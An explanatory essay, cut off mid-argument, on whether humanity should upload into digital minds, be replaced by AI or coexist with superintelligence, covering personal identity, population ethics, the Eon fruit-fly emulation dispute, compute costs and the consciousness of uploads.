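# Should humanity become a digital species or live alongside superintelligence?

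## What is being compared: becoming digital, being replaced, living alongside AI

Mind uploading would move a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Nobody has done it to a human, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it is possible. Some technologists and philosophers think humanity as a whole should aim to leave biology and live as minds run on computers. They think such lives would be better, or that biological humans will otherwise lose their place to superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Others want biological humans to continue and live alongside advanced AI, and a third group would let AI replace humanity altogether.

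The debate is hard to follow partly because its participants use words such as "merge", "posthuman" and "species" loosely, sometimes for quite different outcomes.

### Uploading and the beings it would produce

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain and record its neurons, other relevant components and their connections layer by layer, then load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The original brain would not survive. Nondestructive uploading would get the same information from brain imaging fine enough to capture the activity of single neurons and synapses, and would leave the original alive, but Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. Gradual uploading would use tiny devices that each attach to a neuron, learn to simulate its behaviour and then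 replace it. The devices would move on to other neurons until none of the original ones was left. If each substitute worked perfectly, the person need not notice anything.

The first two methods depend on whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. A successful emulation would be a digital person, meaning a mind with a human's psychology that runs on a computer. The term leaves open whether the digital person is the same person as the biological original, and nondestructive uploading shows why it should. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who is uploaded this way, resulting in BioDave, who still has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who runs on the computer. Both remember being Dave, and it is natural to think that BioDave keeps the house and the friends.

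"Posthuman" is a broader term. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which for him includes appreciating music and humour), and enjoying life and responding to it with fitting emotion. A woman whom medicine kept healthy and active until 300 would be posthuman even with an ordinary brain. An upload with an average memory, running at ordinary speed, would be a digital person but might not be posthuman, unless its freedom from ageing qualifies it.

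Bostrom also separates two claims that enthusiasts tend to confuse: that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, which would give them a reason to want posthumans to exist but no reason to become one.

### Four possible futures

That gap reappears when we ask what would happen to humanity under each proposal. The table sorts the proposals by who would be alive at the end. Superintelligence could exist in any of the four cases.

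| Future | Who is alive at the end | How they are related to people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Full transition | Digital persons, and no biological humans | They are people alive now or descendants of those people, provided that uploading preserves the person; if it does not, they are copies |
| Partial transition | Digital persons and biological humans | Both groups include people alive now or their descendants |
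| Replacement | AI systems that were never human | Humans built them, or built the systems that did; no human continues as one of them |
| Coexistence | Biological humans, with advanced AI beside them | They are people alive now and, later, their children and grandchildren |

I think any transition would most likely be partial, since some people would surely refuse. An essay in The Conversation on humanity's next million years predicts this kind of split, with the most heavily enhanced people drifting away from "holdouts" who think of themselves as the real humans. A partial transition would bring the problems of coexistence, because the people who stay behind would have to live alongside digital persons as well as AI.

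In both full transition and replacement, biological humans are gone and machines hold minds, but the two differ in who benefits. If uploading works as its advocates hope, the people who give up their bodies in a transition receive longer or richer lives. In a replacement, any benefit goes to others, even if the replacement is gentle. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) sketches one story in which some humans merge with machines into cyborgs, and AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while most other humans stay on Earth or quietly die out. In another story, an AI kills everyone. The first is much less terrible, and for the people who become cyborgs it is closer to a transition, because they share in what follows. The humans who do not merge mostly have no part in the new civilisation.

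The line between transition and replacement depends on whether an upload is the original person or only a copy, which is disputed. If it is only a copy, a full transition by destructive uploading kills everyone who takes part and replaces them with digital persons who have their memories. This would still differ from replacement by AI that was never human, because something of each person's character and attachments would carry on. But it would no longer benefit the people who signed up.

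### How transition and replacement became entangled

Writers have mixed the two ideas for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a transition in which a patient stays awake while a robot surgeon replaces the brain, layer by layer, with a simulation. The "children" of the title, however, are intelligent machines that people build and that inherit the world from them, and they need never have been human. The futurist Ray Kurzweil then brought the more hopeful idea, the transition, to a large audience. According to Fortune (2026), his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

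The same mixture appears in the best-known quarrel on the subject. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party, in July 2015, Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, told him that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. This account comes from *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report that drew on more than 80 interviews, two of them with guests at the party. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

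Musk told the story again on the witness stand in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, and said that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*), so he had some interest in a founding story that made him humanity's defender, and I would not rely on the details. Still, if the New York Times account is roughly right, Page described two futures in two consecutive remarks, one in which humans join the machines and one in which they may simply lose. The second is close to what people now call successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir. Musk wasn't defending plain coexistence either, at least by 2026, since he told the same court that Neuralink, his brain-chip company, aims at "AI-human symbiosis".

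Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and now runs it, drew the contrast more clearly in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He guessed that humans will either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He preferred the merge because he expected two species to come into conflict if both wanted to be dominant. But his "merge" ranges from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. The friendship would leave everyone as biological as before, so it counts as coexistence under the definitions used here. It is therefore hard to tell from Altman's preference for a merge which future he favours.

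The philosopher Émile Torres, a sharp critic of these ideas, denies that the distinction offers much comfort. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) argues that merging would itself replace the human condition with a posthuman one, and that a rich elite would upload while leaving everyone else behind. The second point is serious, because for a person whom the technology's owners shut out, the arrival of powerful digital persons could be about as bad as the arrival of hostile AI. But that objection is about who gets access and who holds power, and it doesn't remove the difference between people who go on living and people who don't.

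The word "extinction" also obscures the difference between full transition and replacement. In an earlier Salon article (2023), Torres distinguished terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Full transition and replacement are both terminal but not final, so the claim that human extinction would be bad, or that it would be fine as long as somebody succeeds us, applies equally to both.

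### In what sense a "digital species"

Page's insult, Altman's worry about two rival species and Torres's description of uploads as an "entirely novel species" all depend on the assumption that a digital population would be a species. Biology only partly supports this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Species*, biologists have more than twenty definitions of a species, and three are especially prominent. The biological concept defines a species as organisms that can interbreed and have fertile offspring, the phylogenetic concept as organisms that share a unique ancestry, and the ecological concept as organisms that share a distinct niche.

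Digital persons do not breed, so they fail the first test, but so do the many plants, insects and bacteria that reproduce without sex. Digital persons would have a niche of sorts, in data centres that run on electricity. Ancestry is harder to judge. Many biologists and philosophers regard a species as a lineage, a single branch of the tree of life, to which an organism belongs because of its causal ties to the other members and not because it resembles them. The encyclopedia compares this to a family, in which a boy who looks exactly like your son is not thereby your child. An upload has no parents in the ordinary sense and inherits no genes. But its mind does come from a human brain, and the philosopher David Hull, who helped to develop the lineage view, allowed that heredity might be "genetic or otherwise". The phrase "digital species" therefore has some basis, but it is still an analogy,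 because biologists made these concepts to sort evolving populations of organisms, not populations of files that their owners can copy, pause and edit.

On the lineage view, descent makes an organism human, and no mental trait does. A baby born without the capacity for reason belongs to *Homo sapiens*, while an upload with your wit, memories and conscience would, on the usual reading, fall outside it. Species membership therefore doesn't depend on most of what people say they value about humanity. The word "humanity" doesn't help much either, because philosophers who write about extinction have not agreed on its meaning, as Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*.

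It seems better to ask directly about the things that might matter. One is whether the people who exist now survive and do well. Another is descent. The essay in The Conversation describes people who value "the human project", an unbroken chain from our palaeolithic ancestors to our future selves, and who might welcome strange biological descendants but reject software ones. Others care most about a way of life, such as a peaceful village with its friendships and customs, and posthumans don't matter to them as long as the village can carry on.

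### Better for whom

People who agree on all these facts can still rank the four futures differently, because they disagree about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist in any case. If a couple could have a happy child, the child's happiness gives them no reason on this view to have the child, since nobody is worse off if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson as saying that we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people".

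On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better because it contains more or better lives, whoever lives them. In Derek Parfit's standard example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The choice changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people who live in the poorer future would never have been born if the community had conserved. If their lives are worth living, the policy has harmed none of them. Most of us still think it was wrong, and the impersonal view can explain why, since the later lives are worse than those other people would have had.

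Suppose a larger number of happier AI minds replaced eight billion humans. An impersonal view that adds up well-being can favour this, assuming that the AIs have any well-being. A person-affecting view counts every loss to the humans but not the AIs' happiness, because the AIs would exist only if the replacement went ahead. But it may provide much weaker grounds for objecting to a replacement in which people merely stop having children, since that kills nobody. Those who want humanity to continue for its own sake therefore can't rely on the person-affecting view alone.

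Adding up well-being has an awkward consequence of its own, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. If eight billion people each have a well-being of 100, the total is 800 billion. If a trillion people, including the original eight billion, each have a well-being of 1, their lives are barely worth living, but the total is 1,000 billion, so the second world counts as better. This choice is mostly theoretical for biological humans, but digital minds might be easy to copy, so somebody could face it.

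Copying also raises a problem for person-affecting views. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley considers cases in which one person divides into two. He argues that such views must either face versions of the problems that impersonal views face or be less person-affecting than they seem. Nondestructive uploading closely resembles these cases. On a person-affecting view, if DigiDave is a new person, his happiness gave Dave no reason to create him. If DigiDave is somehow Dave, his happiness counts in full, and perhaps that of a thousand further copies does too.

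## Whether uploading would let humans keep pace with superintelligence

Some people who would never give up their bodies for a better life might still do so to avoid losing control of the future to AI. The argument that they should has four steps:

1. AI systems will come to think far faster and better than biological brains.
2. Beings that think much more slowly and less well than their neighbours lose control of their own future.
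3. Engineers can speed up, copy and improve a mind that runs on a computer, and they cannot do this to a brain.
4. So humans who want to keep control of their future should become digital.

Chalmers sees four options for humans in a world with AI far beyond our level: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation would keep us from seeing progress elsewhere. Inferiority may not be workable, because the artificial systems "will almost certainly function enormously faster than we can", and it could make our lives less significant. He would prefer to be a peer of these systems, which leaves integration, where humans become superintelligent themselves. Enhancing the brain might be enough at first, but to match machines in the long run "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely".

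Altman worries less about speed than about humans and AI becoming two rival species. He treated superhuman AI as certain unless we destroy ourselves first, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and speed alone would not produce that, since people whose brains run at the same speed often fight each other.

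Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, makes the most direct argument for uploading based on speed. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), described a future upload that is free from illness and death, "can run faster than real time and keep up with AI", and has the original person's values and moral intuitions. He added that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons.

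Brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it, offer a weaker version of the same idea. They leave the person alive and biological, which avoids the question of whether the result is only a copy. In January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own interface start-up, according to the critical blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that humans will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". Altman wrote in a 2025 post, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, that "the merge happens slowly".

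A brain-computer interface speeds up only communication between the brain and the computer. Neurons still work at the same speed, so the brain becomes the slowest part of the pair as the computer improves. Interfaces could make people much better at using AI, perhaps for a long time, but having a mind that engineers can speed up or copy would require uploading.

### What researchers can do now

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews twenty years of progress and distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. To build an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring, and turn the data into a working model.

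Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre and holds about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain. The largest human piece is about the same size and makes up 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

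So it was a surprise when Eon announced on 8 March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The team took a published fly connectome, applied a simple neuron model that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in *Nature* in 2024, and connected the result to a simulated body. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: the map of connections, their strengths (estimated from synapse counts), which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a rule by which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. He also cautioned that the model has no rule for changing its connections, so the fly cannot form long-term memories, and that the team could not trace the fly's motor neurons because nobody had scanned the original fly's body.

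Andregg did not explain what the 91% measures, and the figure does not appear in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published two days later. It describes a cycle that repeats every 15 milliseconds, in which events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain steer the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of the few in the model should affect, for example, turning speed. Separate controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual system was mostly "decorative" because it had little effect on what the virtual fly did.

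The Carboncopies Foundation, which campaigns for rigorous standards in the field, objected within weeks. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model produced much of the behaviour. If the body model can already walk and groom, even random numbers could make it look like a fly, so a viewer cannot tell from the video whether the brain model is any good. A proper test would compare the firing of the model's 100,000 or more neurons with that of the neurons in a living fly. An upload should also carry the memories of an individual animal, and a model without them is generic.

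The objection looks correct, and Eon's engineers concede most of it. They warn that their results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour, and call the fly a research and demonstration platform. The main result left is Shiu's earlier one, which is still interesting because a model built almost entirely from wiring reproduced some simple responses, such as the feeding response to sugar.

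That result may not carry over to people. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that fly brains are wired very similarly from one fly to the next, and the wiring drives most of what they do. The mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu's model worked without this information because it gave every neuron the same properties. A person who uploads wants to keep memories and habits, which come from learning, so a simulated fly that cannot learn is weak evidence that uploading a person would work.

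Some of this work is progressing quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that a newer connectome of a male fly covers over 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that carries motor signals to the body, which Eon lacked. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and in September 2026 he still concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but no mouse connectome exists yet.

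### From a fly to a person

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) tries to estimate what a human emulation would require and when it could arrive. djbinder divides the task into scanning a particular brain and working out the rules by which neurons operate and change.

Scanning a human brain is difficult mainly because of the scale. The brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, and a scan must resolve details of around 15 nanometres. Electron microscopes can do this, but one machine would take about 190,000 years to scan a whole brain, and the total cost would be on the order of $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. If researchers could combine it with the fastest existing optics, 16,000 microscopes might finish in a year for perhaps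 $4 billion. Both methods destroy the brain, so a team that later discovered it had failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. It would therefore want to practise on mice first.

The rules for how neurons behave and change are the bigger unknown. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but not for how its connections change over hours and days, which is how people learn. Those equations are hard to get because imaging a synapse in enough detail kills the tissue. Most models therefore keep the connections fixed, as Eon's fly does. A human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not keep pace with AI because it could not learn or even remember the conversation.

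Getting the rules slightly wrong might also produce an emulation that is coherent but altered, like someone after years on a drug. djbinder points out that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all noticeably change emotion or memory.

Max Schons, who co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, guesses in a passage djbinder quotes that a convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The memo's summary puts expert forecasts at the mid-2040s at the earliest, generally for a few seconds of simulated brain activity, not a lasting life. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites an older forecast by the researcher Anders Sandberg, with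 a median of 2064. djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

AI could shorten the wait by doing the research. But djbinder thinks that if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, the first emulation would still take six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. More intelligence cannot speed up the physical steps much. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and the mouse trials and human scan come after that.

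A year is not long, but the order of events is a problem for the argument. If AI has to develop uploading, then powerful AI will exist while every human is still biological. Chalmers allows for this and suggests that humans might be upgraded because the AI systems are "designed to value our enhancement". If they are, humans will have fallen behind without disaster, and if they aren't, uploading will probably come too late. The best reply is that humans might lose control slowly. They might still be in charge two years after superintelligence arrives but not fifty years after, and they could use the time to upload. That may be right, but keeping their place would then depend first on building AI that cooperates with slower beings, and only later on uploading.

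### What it would cost to run everyone

Even if all these problems were solved, running a human brain in real time with moderately detailed neurons would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, going by Zanichelli and colleagues' data. The H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use in large numbers, performs about 67 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second, so one brain would need roughly 200,000 chips. Software can greatly reduce the computation, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second and a program doesn't have to update a synapse until a signal reaches it. Memory then becomes the main limit. djbinder estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips per person, with a central figure of 20,000, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour.

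djbinder uses a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will equal 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per person, that stock could run 2,000 uploaded people. Running all 8 billion people would take 1.6 × 10^14 H100s, four million times the stock. Running one person would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

| Chips per person | Chips for 8 billion people | Multiple of the projected stock at the end of 2026 | Cost per person per year |
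|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 8 million | $700 million |
| 20,000 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 4 million | $350 million |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10^13 | 2 million | $175 million |
| 1 | 8 × 10^9 | 200 | $17,500 |

The last row is a deliberately generous case. Carlsmith, whom djbinder cites, estimated in 2020 that the brain's cognitive work takes about 10^15 operations per second, and one H100 can deliver roughly that on the calculations it does best. Nobody knows whether an emulation of a particular person could run on so little computation. If it could, many people in rich countries could afford one, but emulating all of humanity would still take 200 times the world's chips.

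Keeping pace also depends on speed, and here Andregg's figure of a billion is misleading. It may be about right for one transistor compared with one neuron, but a brain has 86 billion neurons working at once, so each of the 20,000 chips has to emulate about 4.3 million of them. The emulation also advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish each step and exchange results before the next one can start.

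djbinder puts the limit for an uploaded brain at about five times human speed. At that speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step of the simulation. The calculation takes about 11, which leaves 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. At a hundred times, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. The largest brain simulation so far, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of real time.

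At five times human speed, an emulated person could do a week's work in a day and a half, but would not come close to matching AI. djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to run one person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An hour of the emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, while a senior professional charges about $200.

These estimates are rough. The memo's ideas and main text are djbinder's, but an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, mostly wrote the appendices, one of which contains the detailed working behind the chip count. At least one estimate, the central figure of 20,000 chips, seems too low by a factor of two or three, unless the emulation can store its synapses more compactly. djbinder estimates that an emulation must hold 3 to 5 petabytes in memory, which would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

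Other errors could be much larger and could go either way. The requirements would rise, possibly by a lot, if learning depends on molecules that the model leaves out. They would fall if most synapses are dispensable, or if engineers could train a smaller neural network to behave like the full emulation. Chips designed for emulation might overcome both the memory and speed limits, since djbinder assumes AI chips and present-day networks. The world's stock of chips is also growing fast. If it kept multiplying by 2.5 a year, the forecast rate for 2026 to 2027, it would reach the 8 billion chips of the generous case in about six years and 1.6 × 10^14 in about 17. Seventeen years of such growth is hard to imagine, but the chip count alone cannot rule out mass uploading forever.

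Cheaper chips make uploads less expensive to run, but they help AI just as much. An emulation has to copy how the brain works, including everything that evolution built for moving a body and staying alive, while AI developers can leave out whatever doesn't help. An upload faithful to a human brain would therefore probably cost more to run than an AI of the same ability, whatever the price of computing.

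### Whether an upload that kept up would still be human

A faithful emulation running at five times human speed would fall behind superintelligence, so an upload would have to change itself to keep pace. It could try adding memory, rewiring the parts that slow it down, or handing more and more of its thinking to AI components. But the appeal of uploading was that the winner would be one of us, and an upload that changed itself this much might no longer count as human.

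Drugs that only slightly change brain chemistry can alter a person's mood and memory, and making someone intelligent enough to compete with superintelligence would take a far bigger intervention. Nobody knows how to make a brain much smarter while leaving its values alone. One crude method would be to try many random changes on copies of an uploaded brain and keep the copies that score best on intelligence tests. Because this selects only for intelligence, other traits, including kindness, could change unchecked. Whether the result would be the same person depends on what counts as survival, but even if it were, its values might be unfamiliar.

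People change enormously between the ages of five and fifty, yet few people think the child became a different person. An upload that improved itself slowly, and checked at each stage that it still endorsed what it was becoming, might likewise keep much of what mattered to it. But competition would push uploads to change faster. An upload that stopped for a decade to reflect would fall behind AI systems and other uploads that kept improving. The argument for gradual self-improvement is therefore strongest when uploads are under no pressure to keep up, which is also when it is least needed.

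### Emulation as a way to make AI safer

Even if most people could never upload, a few emulations might make AI safer for everyone. The usual proposal is to copy some trusted people and run them fast during the dangerous period when AI is overtaking us, to work on controlling it. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon treated emulation as a step towards safe AI and "not a stable resting point". The proposal is attractive because an emulated human would start with human values, whereas developers have to instil them in an AI.

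A common objection is that the research itself is dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, since it could make itself smarter and then somehow stop AI from killing everyone. But it argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems along the way would be "quite bad", because AI developers could use what researchers had learned about the brain long before anyone had emulated a person. Eon's plans give this some support, since one of the three uses Andregg lists for emulation is discovering "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented". A commenter on the same LessWrong post mostly agreed, but thought mapping the wiring of whole brains did more good than harm.

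djbinder tried to estimate the harm. Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, and a $100 million investment in emulation amounts to about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by a little under a day, with a range from a few hours to four days. This treats research as a steady trickle of useful ideas, while the people who worry about it mostly fear a single breakthrough. djbinder considers that too, as a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years, and calls the figure generous. Averaged out, it raises the contribution of neuroscience from 3% to 10%, and the delay avoided is still only days. But an average can hide a small chance of a very large effect, and that chance is what ought to worry us if the breakthrough view is right.

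The same memo also finds the benefits small. Emulations would probably arrive too late and cost too much to provide the extra labour, and the scan would kill the trusted people, at least temporarily. djbinder thinks a flawed copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might not be trustworthy, because it would live in circumstances no human has faced, and people are not always trustworthy in ordinary ones. Developers can at least look inside an AI model, and they will have spent far more effort testing it than testing an emulation.

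People propose emulations mostly because they doubt that developers can make AI trustworthy, and if they are right, the effort spent on testing is not much comfort. We also have thousands of years of experience with how humans go wrong, though none of those humans could copy themselves or edit their own minds.

A more modest proposal is that AI developers could consult an emulation as a reference for human values. djbinder makes what seems a strong reply, that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people without subjecting them to a fatal brain scan.

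Emulations can matter only if something holds AI back while researchers build them. djbinder models a worldwide moratorium that has the same chance h of collapsing each month, while emulations take T = 12 months to develop. Early investment that saves Δ months helps only if the moratorium collapses in the last Δ months before emulations would otherwise have been ready. The probability of this is roughly hΔe^(−hT), which peaks at Δ/(eT) when h = 1/T. With Δ = 0.3 months, djbinder's guess at what $100 million would buy, the peak is about 0.9%, but djbinder uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

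djbinder then multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that countries would agree to a moratorium in that case, and a ten-percentage-point cut in existential risk if everything worked. The $100 million would lower existential risk by about three in a million. The two 10% figures are guesses, and someone who put both at 50% would get an answer 25 times as large. djbinder's calculation also covers only the arrival of advanced AI, and leaves aside what emulations might be worth to people later, once that danger had passed.

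## Whether the person who is uploaded survives

Even cheap, fast uploading would be useless as a way of staying alive if it killed the people who went through it. Whether someone would survive depends on whether the upload would be conscious, meaning that it would have experiences of its own, and whether it would be the same person who was scanned.

An upload could be conscious without being you. Chalmers uses the case of a twin who matches you molecule for molecule to show that even a perfect copy of a person's organisation need not be that person. The twin is as conscious as you are, but if someone kills you and spares the twin, you are dead. If the upload has no experiences, it hardly matters who it counts as, because nobody is there to benefit.

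### Whether an upload would be conscious

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects, and how it interacts with other states. The material matters only for whether it can support that organisation. Computational functionalists add that the organisation is a computation, so a digital computer could run it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) distinguishes functionalism from computational functionalism, because brains may do things that digital computers can only approximate.

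Chalmers uses a thought experiment about gradual uploading to argue that uploads would be conscious. Surgeons replace your neurons one by one with silicon devices that work perfectly, while you talk, laugh and describe the sunset just as you would have without the surgery. By the end you have no neurons left, and your experience has vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

Chalmers thinks sudden disappearance is the least likely outcome. If replacing one neuron with a device ended experience, surgeons could instead replace that neuron in ten smaller pieces. Either experience would fade over the ten replacements, or replacing one piece would end it, and the surgeons could divide that piece too.

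Gradual fading isn't much easier to believe. Halfway through, you might see only in black and white, yet still praise the colours of a sunset and believe you saw them. You would be "deeply out of touch" with your own experience even though your mind worked as well as ever. Chalmers concludes that your experience would continue throughout. If a brain made wholly of silicon is conscious, an emulation with the same organisation should be conscious too.

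According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If experience depends on living neurons, it would change as the neurons were lost, and the patient might not notice.

Block is right that the patient's failure to report a change proves nothing, since the thought experiment stipulates that the patient will behave and talk exactly as before. Chalmers therefore has to rely on how strange the alternative is. People often miss a change for a moment, but the patient would be wrong about nearly everything they saw for the rest of their life. Some people with brain damage go blind and insist they can see, but they walk into furniture, whereas the silicon patient could correctly describe every painting in a gallery.

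Other critics doubt that the surgery is possible. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Seth cites, points to nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain by drifting through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their firing depends partly on their own maintenance needs. If silicon neurons cannot match all this, the patient's behaviour will change, and we lose the reason for thinking that experience stays the same.

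This is a bigger problem for the surgery than for an emulation, which could in principle simulate the gas as well as the neurons, though that would take more computation. But Chalmers's argument about emulation relies on half-silicon brains as an intermediate step. Seth thinks we learn little about the real world by imagining things that the laws of nature may rule out, and if half-silicon brains are among those things, the argument is much weaker.

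Seth favours biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Engineers separate software from hardware so that a program gives the same result on any machine, but evolution had no reason to do this. A neuron sends signals while it repairs itself and manages its energy, and each activity affects the others. A computer that copied only the signalling might leave out whatever produces experience.

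Seth doesn't claim to have disproved computational functionalism, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. An emulation would be organised far more like a brain than a chatbot is, but its hardware would be no more alive than a chatbot's.

It is also unclear how much of this depends on life itself. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Milinkovic and Aru's view that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, in which continuous processes run alongside the discrete firing of neurons and large-scale activity cannot be cleanly separated from small-scale activity. They allow that something non-biological might compute in this way. If they are right, a person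 might survive on some future machine but not on today's chips.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) take a stricter view in *Position*. They argue that experience is a fundamental part of reality and that a self-maintaining living body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. They conclude that an AI is "at best a functional mimic", and the same reasoning would apply to an upload. But the claim that experience is fundamental does not imply that only living things have it. Panpsychists accept that claim and attribute experience to all matter.

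Another group of theories ties consciousness to the physical causes at work inside a system. The best known is integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. It holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts constrain one another, so whether a computer is conscious depends on its wiring rather than its program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) offers a comparison: a simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose, because the chip that runs it lacks the chemistry of a leaf.

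Chalmers agrees that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, for example, but a simulated computer is still a computer. The dispute is whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing, and no experiment has settled it. If consciousness depends on the physical wiring, the same upload could be conscious on one machine and unconscious on another while saying exactly the same things on both.

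The median expert surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) put the chance that computers could in principle have experiences at 90%. Some gave brain emulation as a reason. However, people who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to believe in them, and the question was whether any computer system could be conscious, which is easier to accept than that a particular emulation would be. A very detailed emulation still seems more likely than not to be conscious, because nobody has shown that consciousness requires something in living tissue that an emulation must lack. But there are several specific candidates for what that might be, and 90% would be too confident for an upload on ordinary chips.

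### Two arguments that cannot both be right

Suppose that uploads are conscious. Chalmers offers one argument that destructive uploading would still kill you and another that it would not. The pessimistic argument begins with Dave, whose nondestructive upload left BioDave in the old body and DigiDave on the computer:

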